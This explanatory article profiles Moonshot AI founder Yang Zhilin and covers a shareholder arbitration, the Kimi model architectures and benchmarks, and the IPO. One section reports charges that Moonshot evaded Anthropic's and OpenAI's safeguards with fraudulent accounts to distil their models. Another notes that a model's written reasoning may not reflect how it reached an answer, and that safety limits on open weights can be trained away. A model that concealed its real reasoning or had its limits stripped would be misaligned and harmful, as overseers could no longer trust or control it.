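Zhu also argues that the approval was flawed because Zhang Yutong, a managing partner at GSR until 2024, had an undisclosed interest in it. He says Zhang received 9 million Moonshot shares the day it was founded, which DoNews puts at about 14% of the original stock, more than Recurrent got. Fund partners have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their investors' interests before their own. Zhu says she broke this duty by hiding her shares and that GSR dismissed her for it.

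Zhu says that Zhang Yutong concealed her interest when she signed the Recurrent board's resolution, which he dates to January 2024. But according to the lawyers' letter, she had resigned as a Recurrent director in 2022. She may have signed in some other capacity, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Yang says he invited her to be a co-founder because he had little experience of business, strategy and fundraising. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that she had to work for four years and meet performance targets to earn the shares, whereas Recurrent's shareholders could sell theirs immediately. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the shares were a gift, but it does not settle whether she should have told GSR and Recurrent about them. The Chinese business outlet Yicai made a similar criticism of Yang's statement at the time, according to DoNews.

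In December 2024, Zhu offered to drop the claims against Yang and the other founders. He said he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and did not care about the shares. Reuters could not establish whether she has ever commented on the allegations.

### Why the claim is worth $700 million and not $3 billion

Recurrent and its investors now want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. With the 9.5% that Recurrent received at the start, that would bring the total to 20%. One person told Reuters that the additional shares could be worth more than $700 million, based on a valuation of $30 billion in June 2026, although 10.5% of $30 billion is $3.15 billion.

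The difference probably comes from dilution. When a company raises money it usually issues new shares, so the original ones become a smaller fraction of the total. In February 2024, Moonshot raised $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion including the new money, according to The Next Web (2026). If it issued new shares for the full amount, the new investors received 40% of the company and the existing shares fell to 60%. Another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, in August 2024, would have taken a further tenth. After these two rounds, the disputed shares would represent

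10.5% × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 5.7%

of the company. The $700 million figure implies only about 2.3%, because $700 million divided by $30 billion is 0.023. Moonshot's first round in 2023, its later rounds and any shares it issued to employees could account for the rest, but Reuters did not publish the calculation. The amount also changes with the company's price. At Moonshot's later valuation of $50 billion, a 2.3% stake would be worth nearly $1.2 billion.

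### From arbitration to settlement talks

The case moved slowly at first. TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025) reported that by late February 2025 both sides had paid the arbitration centre and the tribunal was in place. Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

In July 2026, The Telegraph reported that the parties had reached a settlement, and MoneyWeek's profile *Yang Zhilin* repeats this without giving any terms. The claim was probably wrong or premature, because Reuters reported on 12 October that the dispute was still in arbitration and that Moonshot's executives were in talks to settle it before the company's planned listing in Hong Kong. Reuters's sources did not know whether a deal was near.

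One of them did not expect the dispute to stop the listing, but said it could complicate the process by raising questions about governance, ownership and disclosure. A settlement with Yang and Zhang Yutao might not end the matter because, according to the March letter, Recurrent and its investors were considering a separate action against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

No settlement or ruling had become public by early December 2026. But arbitration in Hong Kong is generally confidential, so the parties could end the case without announcing it.

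## Founding and running Moonshot AI

Yang was already looking for people to form a team when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Tencent News in February 2024 that he expected the launch to bring in the money and researchers that a company pursuing AGI would need. He spent a month or two of that winter in the United States. One night there, he worked out the cost of training models and serving users and concluded he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought nobody would believe it was possible.

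Yang started raising money in February 2023, before he had left the US. In the Recurrent arbitration, the investors object to this timing. By his account, he had only about a month, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT in January and April would have been too late. He founded Moonshot on 1 March. The first round, mostly from Chinese investors, fell short of $100 million, but a second brought the total for 2023 to nearly 2 billion yuan, or about $280 million. Alibaba led the $1 billion round in February 2024.

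Most of the co-founders, including Zhang Yutao, were friends from Tsinghua. Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin had both worked on image recognition, Zhou at the Chinese company Megvii and Wu at Facebook. Yang also brought in Zhang Yutong. The company's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album. The company had 30 to 40 employees for much of its first year and 80 by February 2024.

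### The argument for long context

Yang said he chose long context as Moonshot's first technical goal as soon as the company existed. He set out his reasons in early 2024, to Tencent News and to the Chinese newsletter Overseas Unicorn. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A language model is becoming a new kind of computer. An ordinary computer can process anything that people can encode as 0s and 1s, and a model can process anything they can turn into tokens.
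2. Computers need memory, and a model's context window is its memory. Ordinary computers' memory has grown by several orders of magnitude, so context windows should too.
3. The lasting value of an AI product lies in how well it adapts to each user.
4. A user's whole history with the model can fit into a large enough window. The model can then adapt by drawing on that history, and nobody has to retrain it for each person or purpose. Yang expected such retraining, known as fine-tuning, to disappear eventually.

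He supported the second step with a short history of context lengths. By his figures, the word2vec method of 2013 used a context of about five words, recurrent networks used from 20 to several tens, Transformers used thousands and Kimi used hundreds of thousands. He said today's problems would disappear with a context of a billion tokens.

This history is oversimplified. His own Transformer-XL paper found that recurrent networks used 300 to 500 words of context. Transformers replaced them partly because they train much faster on large amounts of text, which has little to do with memory. A model can also accept a long text without using it well. Yang knew this and insisted that the number of tokens meant little unless the model could also recall details accurately, reason about them and follow long instructions. He called this goal "lossless" long context.

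Kimi's 200,000-character input attracted users. Some uploaded 50 CVs at once and asked Kimi to screen them, a use Moonshot had not thought to test. The chatbot had 36 million monthly users by November 2024. But its lead in input length was short-lived, because Google announced a model with a 1-million-token context window in the same month that Yang gave these interviews.

### Reasoning, DeepSeek and the turn to open weights

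Yang had begun to change direction before DeepSeek became famous. In early 2024 he decided to drop Moonshot's other products and concentrate on Kimi. That November he presented k0-math, a model that works through math problems at length, and told reporters that reasoning would set the upper limit of what AI could do. He thought pre-training had room for perhaps one more generation of improvement, and expected most progress after that to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

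In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify it. Moonshot published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day and got far less attention. The Kimi app fell from third place among Chinese AI apps in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025. Moonshot cut its advertising and focused on its models, and in July 2025 it released Kimi K2 with open weights.

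This reversed Yang's earlier position. In February 2024 he had said that open models were behind closed ones and would probably stay there. He argued that it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away, though one that had fallen behind might do so. In March 2026 he gave a speech in Beijing on how open-source AI speeds up progress (Li Wenyao, *2026中关村论坛*, 2026). His old reasoning still fits Moonshot's position quite well, since the company concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

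Long context remained important, but for a different reason. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) summarises a talk from that January in which Yang linked long context to agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. K2 could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Each result adds to the text the model must take into account, so an agent can fill a large context window in a single job. The second step of the 2024 argument has therefore held up better than the third, since memory has so far proved more valuable for long tasks than for knowing the user.

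### K2, K3 and K3.1 Pro

| Model | Launch | Parameters | Context window | Independent result at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens | top open-weight model on Arena, where users compare answers |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1 million tokens | first on Arena for front-end coding |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | about 3 trillion | probably 1 million tokens | fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's index |

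K2's context window was about the same size as the first Kimi chatbot's, so its appeal came from other features. All three models are mixtures of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 out of 896. This design lets developers add parameters without a matching increase in computation.

For K2, Yang's team replaced Adam, the usual procedure for adjusting parameters in training, with Muon, a newer one from outside researchers. He said it let the model learn about twice as much from the same text. Muon could make training unstable at this scale, because the scores that determine how much one token affects the processing of another sometimes grew too large. The team fixed this with QK-Clip, which scales down the parameters that produce a score whenever it passes a set limit.

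K3's main change concerns long text. In ordinary attention, a million tokens make a trillion pairs. Kimi Delta Attention avoids this by keeping a table of numbers, *S*, whose size stays the same however long the text is. For each new token the model updates the table:

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

Here *k* is a key, which works like a label, and *v* is the information to store under it. First, α fades parts of the old table. The bracket then removes some or all of what the table held under that key, and the last term writes in the new information. β sets the strength of both the removal and the writing. Computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. In his January talk, Yang reported a speed-up of 6 to 10 times and better results than full attention on long tasks.

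In a sense this brings back the running summary used by the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced. A fixed-size table cannot hold everything, so the method loses some information on its own. To compensate, K3 includes one layer of full attention, which can look up any earlier token directly, for every three of these layers.

K3 also has Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers. Yang described this to his Beijing audience as attention rotated by 90 degrees, so that it works across the network's depth as well as along the text. Moonshot estimates that its changes to design and training make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

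K3 was well received. In O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026), Arena's chief executive says it might be the biggest release of the year. K3 came third on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026).

K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. Its "3 trillion" parameters are probably K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up, because training of this kind does not normally add any. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives Artificial Analysis's scores for both:

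| Test | What it covers | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | software security | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | work across business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 23% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index | overall score | 44 | 55 |

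The model improved a great deal on tasks that require it to act step by step, but only a little on those that require it to know or work out a hard answer. This improvement is also evidence against a broad reading of Yang's claim about fine-tuning, because retraining achieved what a million-token context window had not. But Yang was talking mainly about adapting a model to individual users, and he may still be right about that.

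Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Such limits are hard to enforce once the weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to remove them.

The decisions Yang has claimed or explained in public are strategic: founding the company, starting with long context, selling to consumers and cutting the other products. He clearly understands the technical work in detail, but large teams designed and trained the models, and in speeches he presents their results as the company's. One can credit him with a large part of Transformer-XL, but it would be wrong to credit him personally with Kimi Delta Attention.

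### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid others from using their models to build competing ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of illicitly extracting the abilities of its Claude models. It said the three companies together had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. (China Money Network repeats these totals but wrongly describes the three companies as the victims.) In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, and OpenAI said users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

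Reuters reported on 26 November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Reuters' source, a person familiar with Moonshot, said the new safeguards had slowed the company's work. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. O'Brien's July article quotes Beijing calling the American accusations "groundless" but includes no reply from Moonshot.

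Moonshot's accusers are its competitors, and outsiders cannot check their logs. But the November report is based on information from someone who knows the company, and if that person is right, Moonshot relied on distillation enough that losing it would matter.

It is still unclear how much distillation contributed to K3. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion used to pre-train K2. So distillation cannot have replaced pre-training. It could have mattered much more in the later stages of training, where a fairly small number of good worked examples can greatly improve a model's coding or reasoning. Some of the exchanges may have come too late to affect K3, which appeared two months before Anthropic gave the larger figure.

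A model's answers do not show how its layers work, so the design of the models is a separate matter. Moonshot borrowed design ideas from published research. K3's full-attention layers use a method that DeepSeek introduced, and Kimi Delta Attention develops earlier work by others. American companies have also built on Moonshot's work. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its main products on Kimi K2.5.

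### Yang's views on AGI and safety

Yang told Tencent News in February 2024 that AGI was the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. He expected "some degree of AGI" within three years and thought true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He saw two milestones ahead, which were a single model for text, images and video, and AI that improves without new human data. That November he said the field was still at an early stage. Moonshot has since reported a modest step towards the second milestone. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising the low-level programs that run on its chips.

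Yang's confidence rests on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as their size, data and computing power grow. When asked in 2024 how likely scaling was to ultimately fail, he answered "about 0". By 2026 he was emphasizing efficiency more. In Beijing that March, he said that building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence, and that companies compete on how well they do it.

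He applied the same thinking to safety problems. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and Yang told Overseas Unicorn that this was basically a matter of trust. He thought nobody would need an explanation if a model almost never made things up, and that a model's written reasoning could serve as one. This is a weak point in his position, because a model can be right in every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

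He used "alignment" to mean the training that makes a model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. He thought the main problem was expensive data, which models could help to solve by generating their own, and said that alignment too had a scaling law. Many safety researchers use the word for the harder problem of making sure that a very capable system has the aims its developers intended.

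Yang has spoken briefly about AI risk. When Tencent News brought up the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Yang said they showed how much confidence Hinton had in the technology's progress. Asked how he would protect humanity if he ran the leading AGI company, he said it was too early to answer but that he was willing to work with others and add more safety measures to Moonshot's models. In January 2026, according to ChinaTalk, he explained why he would not stop by quoting a conversation with Kimi. The argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear should not halt progress. It did not address how likely a disaster is.

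On 2 November 2026, Yang spoke on a panel about technology for good at the welcome dinner of a summit for financial leaders in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the host, said the panel discussed how AI and robots could change work, create business and improve lives. News reports of the event did not quote him.

### His position and the planned listing

Li Xukui (2026) reported in *Kimi杨植麟现身香港 对谈红杉资本沈南鹏* that Yang appeared on a panel in Hong Kong as Moonshot's founder and chief executive. Neil Shen of HSG, an early investor in Moonshot, moderated the panel.

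The company's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in June 2026, when Yang said he was in no hurry to go public. By July, China Money Network was reporting that Moonshot had engaged the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs and planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. DoNews put the valuation at $50 billion in October.

Moonshot has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. It first had to unwind a structure in which an overseas holding company owned the business.

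A confidential application does not disclose ownership, so Yang's exact stake should become clear only when Moonshot publishes its prospectus, but the figures in the Recurrent dispute allow a rough estimate. Recurrent and Zhang Yutong together received about 23.5% of the original shares, which left about 76.5% for Yang and everyone else. If that 76.5% has been diluted as much as Reuters's $700 million figure implies, it is now about 17% of the company. Yang would own only part of that, unless he has since received new shares. He may also have more voting power than his stake suggests.

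New investors would also take on a problem with Moonshot's supply of computing power. The company rents it abroad to train its models, and since 19 November data centres outside the US have needed an American licence to provide Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Constantin reports that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027 if the company lost all its overseas access.
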